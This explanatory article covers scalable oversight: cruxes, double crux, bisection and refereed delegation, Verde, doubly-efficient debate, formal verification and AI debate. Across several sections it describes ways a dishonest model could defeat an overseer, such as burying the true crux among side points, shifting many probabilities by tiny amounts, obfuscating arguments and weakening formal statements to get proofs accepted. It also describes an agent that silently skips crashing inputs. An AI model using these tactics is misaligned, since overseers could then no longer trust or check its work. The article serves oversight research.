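# Finding the exact claim on which a model and its overseer disagree

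## What a crux is, and when a disagreement has one

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. The overseer, usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI system, decides whether to accept a model's answer. An overseer who cannot check a long answer may still be able to check one small claim in it. If the dispute depends on that claim, checking it can be enough to accept or reject the whole answer, but the claim is hard to find.

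Training by human feedback can fail when a task is too complicated for a human to judge directly. To address this, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue in short statements while a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models already work on tasks this complicated, including complex proofs, real software and difficult medical diagnoses, and people can no longer simply check the output.

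The strain is measurable in code review. Programmers who want to change a shared program submit a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague traditionally reads before it is added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, and each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is somewhat reassuring, though that measure misses many kinds of defect. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to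 Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across organisations and identifies fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews as likely results. One company, StrongDM, instructs its coding agents that humans must not review code at all.

### Claims, subclaims and leaves

Suppose a model submits a large code change and says it is safe to merge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how an argument over such a change could narrow to something a person can check. A second model, acting as reviewer, claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding model defends the result by tracing the function step by step on that input. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (a package of someone else's code), and says the library does not behave as the coding model assumes.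 The coding model points to the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production environment, the machines that serve real users, runs a different version from the one documented. A human can look up the version number in a minute without reading the change.

The larger claim here is that the change is safe, and the smaller claims that support it are its subclaims. The coding model might offer three: every altered function returns the right values, the change exposes no private data, and engineers can undo it quickly. Such a set of subclaims is called a decomposition. It comes with a combining rule, which determines whether the larger claim is true based on which subclaims are true. In this case, all three must be true. Each subclaim can be split in turn, producing a tree that ends in leaves, which are subclaims small enough for the overseer to check directly, such as the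 one about the library version.

The overseer has less work because a dispute follows only one path through the tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a decomposition by its width *q*, the number of subclaims at each split, and its depth *d*, the number of levels. A tree of width 5 and depth 6 can have 5⁶ = 15,625 leaves, but a dispute involves only six splits, with 30 subclaims in total, and ends at one leaf.

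"All must hold" is only one possible rule. To decide whether the scientific literature supports a drug, one might instead ask whether a majority of studies found it effective. If two thirds of them did, there would still be a majority even if a sixth of all the studies had serious flaws. A single flawed study would therefore not change the conclusion, as it would if all the studies had to hold. This difference is called sensitivity, and it has a formal measure that matters a great deal once a model tries to hide an error.

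Narrowing a dispute involves three jobs: decomposing the claim, selecting which subclaim to examine next, and judging the leaf. In the code example, the coding model decomposes the claim by offering a trace and then the documentation, the reviewing model selects the step to attack, and a human judges. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the model defending the answer both decomposes the claim and selects the next subclaim, while its opponent only puts a probability on each subclaim. In most conversations between people, nobody assigns the jobs, and both sides do some of each.

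### Double crux

The word "crux" in this sense comes from a technique for arguments between people, which Duncan Sabien described in a 2016 essay for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organization that ran workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a statement A, for instance that middle school students should wear uniforms, look for a second statement B that they also disagree about. B must be such that the person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false, and the person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true. In the uniforms case, B might be that uniforms blur class differences, because clothes no longer show whose family has money.

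B is then a crux for both of them, hence "double crux". Both now accept "if B then A" and "if not B then not A". Sabien counts this as success even before anyone has settled B, because the remaining question is one for evidence. *Double Crux*, Sabien's version of the essay for CFAR's handbook, only requires that B could change either person's mind about A.

A crux between a model and its overseer is a subclaim they disagree about that, if settled, would change at least one party's answer to the larger claim. Suppose a coding model and its reviewer disagree about whether production runs the documented version of a library. This is a double crux, meaning it could change both parties' answers, if the model would withdraw its change after learning that production runs another version and the reviewer would approve the change after learning that production runs the documented one. If the reviewer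 would still reject the change because of other objections, the version is a crux only for the model.

A false subclaim is not necessarily a crux. Both parties may believe it, in which case searching their disagreements won't find it. Or the rule for combining subclaims may give the same result whether or not it is true, as when a conclusion depends on a majority of studies and only one is bad. A crux may also be true. The overseer may doubt the library version the model gave, look it up, and find that the model was right.

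Not every disputed subclaim is a crux. The coding model and the reviewer may disagree about whether a comment in the file describes a loop accurately, but the answer doesn't affect whether the change is safe. CFAR's essay describes a similar case between people, in which someone spends ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed the listener's mind. People sometimes cause this wasted effort on purpose. Sabien notes that a person who wants to win an argument has reason to hide the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the other side spends its effort on the rest. A model whose training rewards winning would have the same reason to hide the crux.

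A crux may also go unmentioned. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that skips every input that crashes its program. The agent has in effect decided, without saying so, that those inputs do not matter. Whether they matter is a crux of the decision to accept its work.

Reber and colleagues tested whether models can name their own cruxes, using forecasting questions. They had models answer the same question several times, compared the written answers in pairs, and recorded the factual points on which two answers disagreed and which might have changed the forecast. They also asked a model to name those points in advance. They then pooled the two lists, grouped equivalent points together, and measured the share of groups that contained points from both lists. For 59 basketball games the share was 13.4%, compared with 39.2%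 when they randomly shuffled the labels showing which list each point came from. For 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9%. The models' predictions therefore matched their actual points of disagreement less often than would be expected by chance. Extracting the cruxes from one finished answer worked better, but for the basketball games it still missed most of the cruxes found by comparing many answers. The models were mostly small, the scoring treats trivial and important cruxes alike, and nobody has yet shown how to apply the method to code changes. Still, the results are a bad sign for any oversight scheme that relies on a model to volunteer the point on which its answer depends.

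The same experiments show that two answers can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Reber and colleagues describe two forecasts that both favour a bet on oil, one because world demand will keep growing, the other because demand will peak but supply will shrink faster. An overseer who compares only conclusions would see no dispute.

### Why a disputed leaf must exist

Sabien argues informally that two reasonable people who reach opposite conclusions must have different underlying beliefs, since otherwise they would already agree. This suggests that parties who disagree at the top must also disagree at some leaf. The argument becomes exact with a tree and a combining rule.

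Let the larger claim have *q* subclaims, and let *f* be the rule that combines their answers. The model's answers to the subclaims are *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_q), with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the overseer's are *z*′. The model's answer to the larger claim is then *f*(*z*), and the overseer's is *f*(*z*′). If these differ, then *z*ᵢ ≠ *z*′ᵢ for at least one subclaim *i*, because a function cannot give two outputs for one input. The same reasoning applies to that subclaim, which has its own subclaims and its own rule. Repeating it for *d* levels leads to a leaf on which the model and the overseer disagree.

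The argument leads to a disputed leaf, which may or may not be a crux. Under "all must hold", a model that defends the larger claim accepts every subclaim, so any subclaim the overseer rejects is a crux for the model, because conceding it means conceding every claim above it. It is a crux for the overseer only if the overseer rejects nothing else. Looser rules can leave neither side with a crux. CFAR's essay mentions people who have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Suppose the model accepts all eight and the overseer accepts three, so they dispute five. None of these is a crux for either side, because the model would have to give up four of them before its answer changed, and the overseer would have to accept two.

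When every rule in the tree is "all must hold", a check that finds a leaf false also refutes every claim above it. If the check finds the leaf true, it settles only that leaf, and the parties may still disagree about others.

The argument rests on five premises, and ordinary disputes violate all of them. The two sides must split the claim into the same subclaims, combine the answers by the same rule, and mean the same things by their terms. Every subclaim must have a definite answer, and the splitting must end after a finite number of steps.

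A model and its overseer may decompose the question differently. A coding model may argue function by function, while the overseer reasons from the fact that the last three changes to this part of the program each caused an outage. Their arguments then can't be compared line by line, and the overseer may object to none of the model's claims but still reject its conclusion.

A disagreement about the rule looks similar. An overseer can accept that every test passes but deny that passing tests make a change safe. The model and overseer then agree on every subclaim but reach different conclusions, because they disagree about the step from the subclaims to the claim. Jiang and colleagues include this case by defining a crux as a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion. Some forms of debate also include it, by letting a debater challenge the inference as if it were another subclaim.

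Ambiguous words can create an apparent disagreement or hide a real one. The model might use "production" to mean the main servers, while the overseer also includes the overnight batch jobs, which run an older library. They would then give opposite answers about the library version, each right on its own reading, and the leaf would only appear disputed. A hidden disagreement is harder to notice because the parties accept the same sentence in different senses. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA official in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, though the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. CFAR's procedure therefore has people define their terms before they look for cruxes, and disagreements often disappear at that stage. People who want to understand each other can clarify their terms by asking, but a debate needs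 stronger remedies when a debater benefits from ambiguity.

According to CFAR's essay, both parties should believe that nearly every well-posed question has a definite answer, even if there is no hope of finding it. Whether "this code is easy to maintain" may have no such answer. Even the question of which library version the servers run has none if engineers have upgraded only half of them. The overseer can still rule on such a leaf, but the ruling is arbitrary, and so is any verdict on the larger claim that depends on it.

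Finally, the splitting has to end at a claim someone can settle. Sabien advises people who find B too hard to resolve to look for a C beneath it, then a D, then an E, until they reach something they can research or test, though they may never reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix the depth in advance and leave the last level to human judgement. Their procedure therefore always ends, but this helps only if the human can answer the questions at that level.

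These premises depend on another, that each party's conclusion really follows from the reasons it gives. Sabien acknowledges that two people may check B conclusively and one of them may then find that their belief in A hasn't changed, because they had other reasons for it, perhaps without knowing. A model may deliberately give reasons other than its actual ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that their models mostly follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat their method about as easily as it would defeat debate.

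### Disagreement spread over many small differences

So far we have assumed that both parties answer yes or no. Real reviewers hold most of their beliefs with some degree of confidence, and in that case two parties can disagree strongly without having a crux.

Suppose the safety of the code change depends on 20 subclaims, all of which must hold, and that they are independent, so the failure of one makes no other more or less likely. The model is 99% confident in each subclaim, so its confidence that the change is safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The overseer is 96% confident in each, which gives 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. The model concludes that the change is probably safe and the overseer concludes that it probably isn't, although they differ by only three percentage points on each subclaim.

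If asked for a yes or a no, both parties would say yes to all 20. They share the decomposition and the rule and give identical answers, yet they reach opposite conclusions. This doesn't refute the existence argument, because rounding 96% up to "yes" discards the small doubts, and the overseer's conclusion comes entirely from adding those doubts up. A weaker version of the argument still holds for probabilities. If the two totals differ, at least one of the 20 probabilities must differ, but none of the differences need be large enough to be worth examining.

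Checking leaves one at a time is slow here. If the overseer confirms one subclaim beyond doubt, its total rises from 44% to 46%. It takes four confirmations to pass 50%, and about 15 to match the model's original 82%. Finding a subclaim false would settle the disagreement at once, since all 20 must hold, but by the overseer's own estimate each check has only a 4% chance of doing that. Market-style methods instead try to divide the gap in probability among the subclaims.

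The overall probability also depends on whether the subclaims are independent. If all 20 were either true together or false together, say because each depended on the same library, then 96% confidence in each would mean 96% confidence in the whole. Two reviewers could therefore agree on all 20 probabilities but reach overall figures of 44% and 96% because they disagree about whether the failures would occur together. A list of the subclaims and their probabilities would not show that disagreement.

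The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 search for cruxes in a dispute between people. Twenty-two participants, half worried about AI and half sceptical, spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly answerable by 2030, that would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median worried participant put in 31 hours and the median sceptic 80. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. The best shared question they found was whether independent evaluators would discover dangerous abilities, such as self-replication, in AI systems. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, closing roughly 5% of it.

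Two other findings of the project suggest that premises which failed above also failed here. The most informative questions were largely different for each group, so the groups did not share a decomposition. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust as a guide to the future. This difference is closer to a dispute about the combining rule than about any fact.

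The institute suspects that large disagreements generally lack a decisive question, since "if such a question existed, they would already disagree less." That is plausible for a long-running public controversy in which people have already tried the easy checks, but much less so for a new code change, where the decisive question may be a version number that nobody has looked up. The 2030 limit also excluded most of what the participants thought they disagreed about, such as how soon AI will far surpass people and how well society will respond. The 5% figure therefore concerns near-term questions in one unusually stubborn dispute, and it doesn't imply that the figure for disputes in general is lower.

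### When the overseer has no view

So far we have assumed that the overseer has an answer, or at least a probability, for every subclaim. A reviewer of a code change several thousand lines long does not. If asked whether a given function returns the right value on a given input, the reviewer usually doesn't know, so there is no set of answers *z*′ to compare with the model's. The overseer may distrust the conclusion without being able to name one subclaim that is wrong.

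The usual remedy is to have a second model, the opponent, supply the missing answers. In the code example, the reviewing model gives the opposing answers and the human rules only on the last one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the opponent supply probabilities, which suits the many subclaims it is also unsure about. Jiang and colleagues use two strong models that begin with different answers to an expert-level question. Each reads the other's argument, identifies a crux, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and a weaker model judges the result. The judge reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% when the two models had to defend their opening positions to the end. Software companies have moved toward automated review without any theory of cruxes. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to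 84%.

Substituting an opponent changes which disagreement the search can find. It now looks for a leaf on which two models differ, but the overseer wants to find false leaves, and the search can find those only if the opponent disputes them. Jiang and colleagues call it the agreement trap when both models settle on the wrong answer. For example, if the coding model and its reviewer both assume that production runs the documented version of the library, neither will dispute it, and the overseer will never learn that there was a version number to look up.

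## Bisection: finding the first disputed step when the steps are fixed

Ordinary disputes violate the premises behind the existence argument, but those premises all hold when the claim is that a given program, run on a given input, produced a given output. The program's execution splits the claim into steps, so nobody chooses how to split it. Each step takes the computer from one state (the full contents of its memory and registers) to the next, and the program determines what the next state must be, so each step has a definite answer. The steps come to an end, and the output is right if the computer carried out every step correctly.

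### Refereed delegation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum used this fact to help people who rent computing power from companies they do not trust. They presented the method in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and extended it in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer sends the same program to two servers and accepts the outputs if they match. Otherwise, the servers enter a dispute before a referee, who may be the client and can run only a tiny part of the program.

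Each server commits to its states by sending hashes of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a file of any size. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, so a server can't substitute another state after sending a hash. The servers agree on the starting state, which is the program and its input, but disagree on the final one. The referee asks both for the hash of the state halfway through. If the hashes match, the servers must go from agreeing to disagreeing somewhere in the second half, so the referee keeps that half. Otherwise, the referee keeps the first half. The referee repeats this on the remaining half until only one step is left, with the servers agreeing on the state before it and disagreeing on the state after it, and then runs that step.

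Bisection takes 20 rounds for a program of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps. Suppose one server makes an error at step 700,000. The servers' hashes match after step 524,288, differ after step 786,432, match after step 655,360 and differ after step 720,896. After 16 more rounds, the referee knows that the servers agree through step 699,999 and first disagree at step 700,000. If each hash is 32 bytes, the two servers send a total of 1,280 bytes. A program a thousand times as long would need about ten more rounds.

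The referee doesn't know which server is honest, but it can find out as long as one of them is. The disputed step starts from a state that both servers accept, and the honest server reports only true states, so that state is true. The referee runs one step from it and gets the true next state, which the honest server reported and the other did not. Extra computing power doesn't help the dishonest server unless it has enough to break the hash function. The dishonest server can lie about the intermediate states in any pattern, and can even agree with the honest server again for a while. The search may then miss the first disputed step and find a later one, but any step where the servers go from agreeing to disagreeing is enough to expose the lie.

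A majority vote among servers, by comparison, works only if most of them are honest. Refereed delegation fails if no server is honest. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Verde* that the referee will then expose every liar but one and accept the last one's wrong output. If all the servers give the same wrong output, there is no dispute, which is the agreement trap again.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, and found it practical on commercial cloud servers. Blockchain developers later adopted the idea. Computing on a public blockchain is expensive because many computers repeat every computation. Optimistic rollups do the work elsewhere, post only the results, and treat them as correct unless someone objects. An objection starts a dispute of the kind described above, with a program on the blockchain as the referee. Arun and colleagues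 list Arbitrum, Truebit and Optimism as systems built on this method.

### Verde and the need for exact reproducibility

Verde applies refereed delegation to neural networks. A customer who pays another company to train a model can't easily tell whether the company trained it for the agreed time or added data that gives the model a hidden flaw. A cryptographic proof from a single prover could settle this without a dispute, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a network of 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

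Training is a long series of steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters slightly. The referee first looks for the earliest step at which two trainers' models differ. Hashing a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so hashing it after every step would be slow. Instead, the trainers save a limited number of checkpoints and send all their hashes at once. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the trainers rerun only the segment that leads up to it, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. If they save 100 checkpoints at each level, a dispute over a million steps takes three rounds instead of 20, and each trainer repeats about 1% of the training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this requires a few terabytes of storage. Saving 20 checkpoints at each level reduces that to a few hundred gigabytes, but each trainer then repeats more than 5% of the training.

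One training step is still too much for the referee to run. It consists of many operators, such as the multiplication of two matrices, in a graph that shows which output feeds which input. Each trainer sends a hash for every operator, covering its inputs and outputs. The referee checks that these hashes match the one the trainer sent earlier for the whole step, so that neither trainer can change what it originally claimed. The referee then finds the first operator on which the trainers differ, and can often decide who is right without running it. If the trainers disagree about which operator belongs at that point, the referee checks the customer's specification of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee can trace it to an earlier record that both accept. The referee runs the operator only when the trainers agree on everything except its output. Running it takes about a hundredth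 of the resources needed to run the model.

The procedure assumes that two honest trainers get exactly the same result, down to the last bit, because comparing hashes shows only whether two states are identical, not how close they are. Ordinary machine learning doesn't meet this condition, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because 100.4 is rounded down to 100 both times, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums among many cores, and different GPUs divide them differently. Two honest trainers with different hardware would therefore send different hashes. The search would lead to an operator that both had run properly, and the referee would rule against whichever trainer's rounding differed from its own.

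Arun and colleagues solve this with RepOps, a library of operators that always add in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once, in any order, but adds the terms within each entry one after another. This slows the computation. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a large data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Since two trainers must both do the work, together they use between three and ten times the GPU time of ordinary training, which is still far less computation than a cryptographic proof requires. But RepOps gives reproducible results only when each trainer uses a single GPU, and the tests all used 32-bit numbers. Developers now train large models on many GPUs, commonly at lower precision.

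Verde also shows only that a trainer did what the customer specified. If the customer's data were bad, two honest trainers would produce the same bad model. *Refereed Learning* (2025) addresses model quality more directly. It shows that a client can assess models whose workings it can't see more accurately and efficiently with the help of two competing provers, one of them honest.

### Doubly-efficient debate

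Overseers mostly want to check written reasoning, and many of its steps call for human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) still treats such reasoning as a program. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes instructions to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. A model can follow these instructions much as a computer follows a program, except that a person has to judge whether a study has a clear flaw. The mathematics represents human judgment as an "oracle", a black box that answers yes or no. The debating models only predict the oracle's answers, which takes no human time, but the judge can put a question to actual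 people.

One model writes out every step, including its prediction of each human judgment. The opponent points to one step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, asks people at most one question, and rules for the first model if the step is right and for the opponent if it is wrong. The judge needs to read only the transcript lines that bear on that step.

If the first model's answer is true, it can write a transcript without errors, and any objection will fail. If the answer is false, at least one line doesn't follow from the lines before it, and an opponent that checks them in order will find it. Another version of the protocol uses bisection. The first model states only the halfway point of the computation, the opponent chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this on the chosen half until one step remains. In refereed delegation, the referee compares two accounts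 of the halfway point, but here there is only one, so the opponent has to know which half contains the error.

The main theorem covers any question that someone could settle by following instructions for *T* steps, with human judgments where needed. The honest debater's work is proportional to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than answering the question honestly would take. The number of human judgments is constant, whether a contract has ten pages or a thousand. When human judgments are definite, the honest debater can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the debaters' work and the judge's work are limited. The original 2018 debate proposal limited only the judge's work, and an honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps. Single-prover methods offer comparable efficiency for precisely defined problems.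 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use two competing models instead because, as they point out, the central theorems behind single-prover methods fail once a computation can consult a black box such as human judgment.

People often disagree, so a second version of the theorem allows uncertain judgments. At each step, the first model states the probability that a person would say yes. Suppose the model leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent objects, the judge asks many raters and rules for the first model if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. If the opponent doesn't object, the two models draw a random number to decide the step, with the stated probability of a yes. Both models contribute to the number so that neither can control it.

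Small errors can now add up, as they did with the 20 subclaims about the code change. If a dishonest model shifts each probability by 1/*T* over *T* steps, no single step looks wrong, but the conclusion may change completely. The theorem therefore requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz: if every judgment's probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than *K* times that amount. With *K* = 2, a shift of one percentage point in every judgment moves the conclusion by less than two points. The number of human judgments the judge needs grows with *K*². The method saves nothing once *K* reaches about the square root of *T*, which is 1,000 for a procedure of a million steps.

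The number of judgments can be constant and still very large. Under the formula in the published protocol, when *K* = 1 the judge must collect about 20 million samples of the one disputed judgment to estimate its probability to within a fifth of a percentage point. Proofs like this seldom aim for the smallest possible numbers, and the authors' computer-checked version uses different ones, but nobody could run the protocol with human raters as it stands. Its guarantee is also weaker than with definite judgments. A true claim succeeds with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, although repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap.

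The most serious drawback is that the model must write out all of its reasoning, and the theorem applies only to reasoning that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post to the paper, explains why this may be infeasible. A model may reach an answer in a few steps by using heuristics that no person can judge. A version in steps that people can judge should exist, since human judgment is a kind of computation, but it might be as long as the data from which the model learned its heuristics.

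Suppose a model's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would expand into 1,000 smaller steps that a person can judge. Writing out the full expansion takes a million steps. If the model expands only the step the opponent objects to, it writes 2,000 in total. But the opponent must then be able to identify which of the original 1,000 steps is wrong, and in some arguments neither model can. The same problem affects debates in which the models choose their own subclaims instead of listing every step.

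Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also assume that the models predict human judgment very accurately, and they leave open what happens when people's judgments are wrong. People take part only during training. Once the model is in use, its answer stands unless the opponent objects, so an error the opponent misses reaches the user.

### When a computer checks every step

In formal mathematics, checking a step takes so little computation that nobody has to choose which step to check. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software for writing proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the whole proof if one does not. The overseer therefore doesn't need an opponent or an honest party to find a false step.

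Experts used to need years to write such proofs about real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which the company's model Claude wrote in a project with the verification company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Such tests can find a crash only on an input they try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that in 239 of these test programs, no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed check in the code. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs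 that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The proofs are about 180 million lines long according to OpenNET, and a billion according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Nobody has to read them, but people do have to read the statement that Claude proved and the definitions it depends on, and disputes can still arise over these. The statement is about compiled programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. If the model is inaccurate, a program may crash even though the proof is valid. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler or model each library's programming language, but Keles still considers the part that people must trust to be huge. The proofs don't cover multithreaded programs or hardware faults. A library that silently returned wrong answers could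 also pass, as long as it didn't crash.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, describes how formal models and statements go wrong when an AI system writes them and nobody reviews them. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code for Etcd, a database that runs across several servers. Claude returned what was essentially the published description of Etcd's algorithm. This model passed every check but had little to do with the actual code.

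The statement can also differ from what people meant. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish and colleagues (2026) gave deliberately false steps to models that translate mathematics into Lean. One such step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). One model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. It occurred in every specially trained translator they tested, most often in those best at translating correct statements.

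*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example in which changing the order of two phrases changes what a theorem claims. A theorem of calculus implies that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point, one *x* whose value is at least as great as that of every *y*. If the translation claims that for every *y* there is some *x* whose value is at least as great, it is trivially true, because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean accepts both versions. Such errors are common even in material researchers use to test models. *Ground False* reports that an audit of 367 formal statements from the benchmark ProofNet found that 56% did not faithfully express the original mathematics, and half of those were false.

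These examples look like accidents, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that a model rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. Claude had less opportunity to do this in Anthropic's project because the statements came from existing fuzz tests.

A dispute about a formal statement can also have a small crux. A reviewer can reject the translation about powers of 3 just by noticing that no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. For larger cases, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and looking for differences. Anthropic's project included a similar test. It produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. OpenNET reports that the new interpreter and the standard one gave the same result on 99.95% of about 1.7 million random programs. The roughly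 850 programs on which they differed were all known edge cases.

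## Debate: two models narrow the dispute in turn

Bisection needs a list of steps that both sides accept. Most arguments have no such list, so the parties have to break up the dispute as they go. In the debate protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two competing models do this by answering each other's points.

### The original protocol

Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the human judge picks a winner, so one model's gain is the other's loss. The models are normally copies of one network that learns by playing against itself, as programs for the board game Go do. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, in the hope that it has learned to give only answers it could defend.

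In the paper's example, two models debate where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. Neither mentions beaches or summer temperatures. The first model can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

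The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. That line is good evidence about the others only if each model chose its strongest reply at every turn. Irving and colleagues therefore base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as something to test. Beth Barnes, who later ran trials of debate at OpenAI, also said in an interview with Filan (2021) that a transcript supports the winning answer only if the loser raised the objections that mattered.

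The original paper also describes a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One model says the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The other defends the lemma by citing an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about an inference so small that the judge can check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. If the objecting model loses on that inference, it can't move on to another lemma, because it said the first mistake was in this one. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this check, since a judge could easily miss a flaw in a sentence full of unfamiliar words.

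A model can win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent made several. This rule works better for arguments in which every subclaim must be true than for conclusions drawn from many weak pieces of evidence. To handle weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

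### What debaters with unlimited computing power could settle

To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Alone, the program can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one model proposes answers, the program can also confirm those that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. If two models debate, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

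The proof treats a debate as a game. In a game of limited length, the first player can force a win if there is an opening move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, until the final position is a win. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form. The debaters supply the moves, and the judge checks only the final position. Whether the true answer is yes or no, the model arguing for it always has a winning statement available, whatever its opponent says.

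For example, suppose the question is how many numbers of up to 300 bits are prime. There are more such numbers than atoms in the observable universe. The first model states the total and the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, so the second model picks a half whose count it disputes, and the first model splits that half again. After 300 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

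The judge has little to do, but the second model must know each time which half is wrong. The best counting method known to Irving and colleagues would take roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE, and Barnes told Filan that the assumption is plainly unreasonable for real models. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning instead of drawing the "tempting" conclusion that a person could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need the assumption, but it works only for reasoning that a person could have checked in full.

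*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge can settle any question that debate can settle efficiently by reading only a small part of the debate. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a computation made of about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. One debater writes out the value of every gate, the other uses 20 bits to name a faulty one, and the judge reads those bits plus the gate's value and its two inputs. This proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, so it shows that the judge can read very little, but not that a real opponent could find the faulty gate.

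### An experiment with pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw an image hidden from the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the digit to the judge, four or six in total. The judge was a small neural network trained in advance to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The player whose digit the judge rated more likely won.

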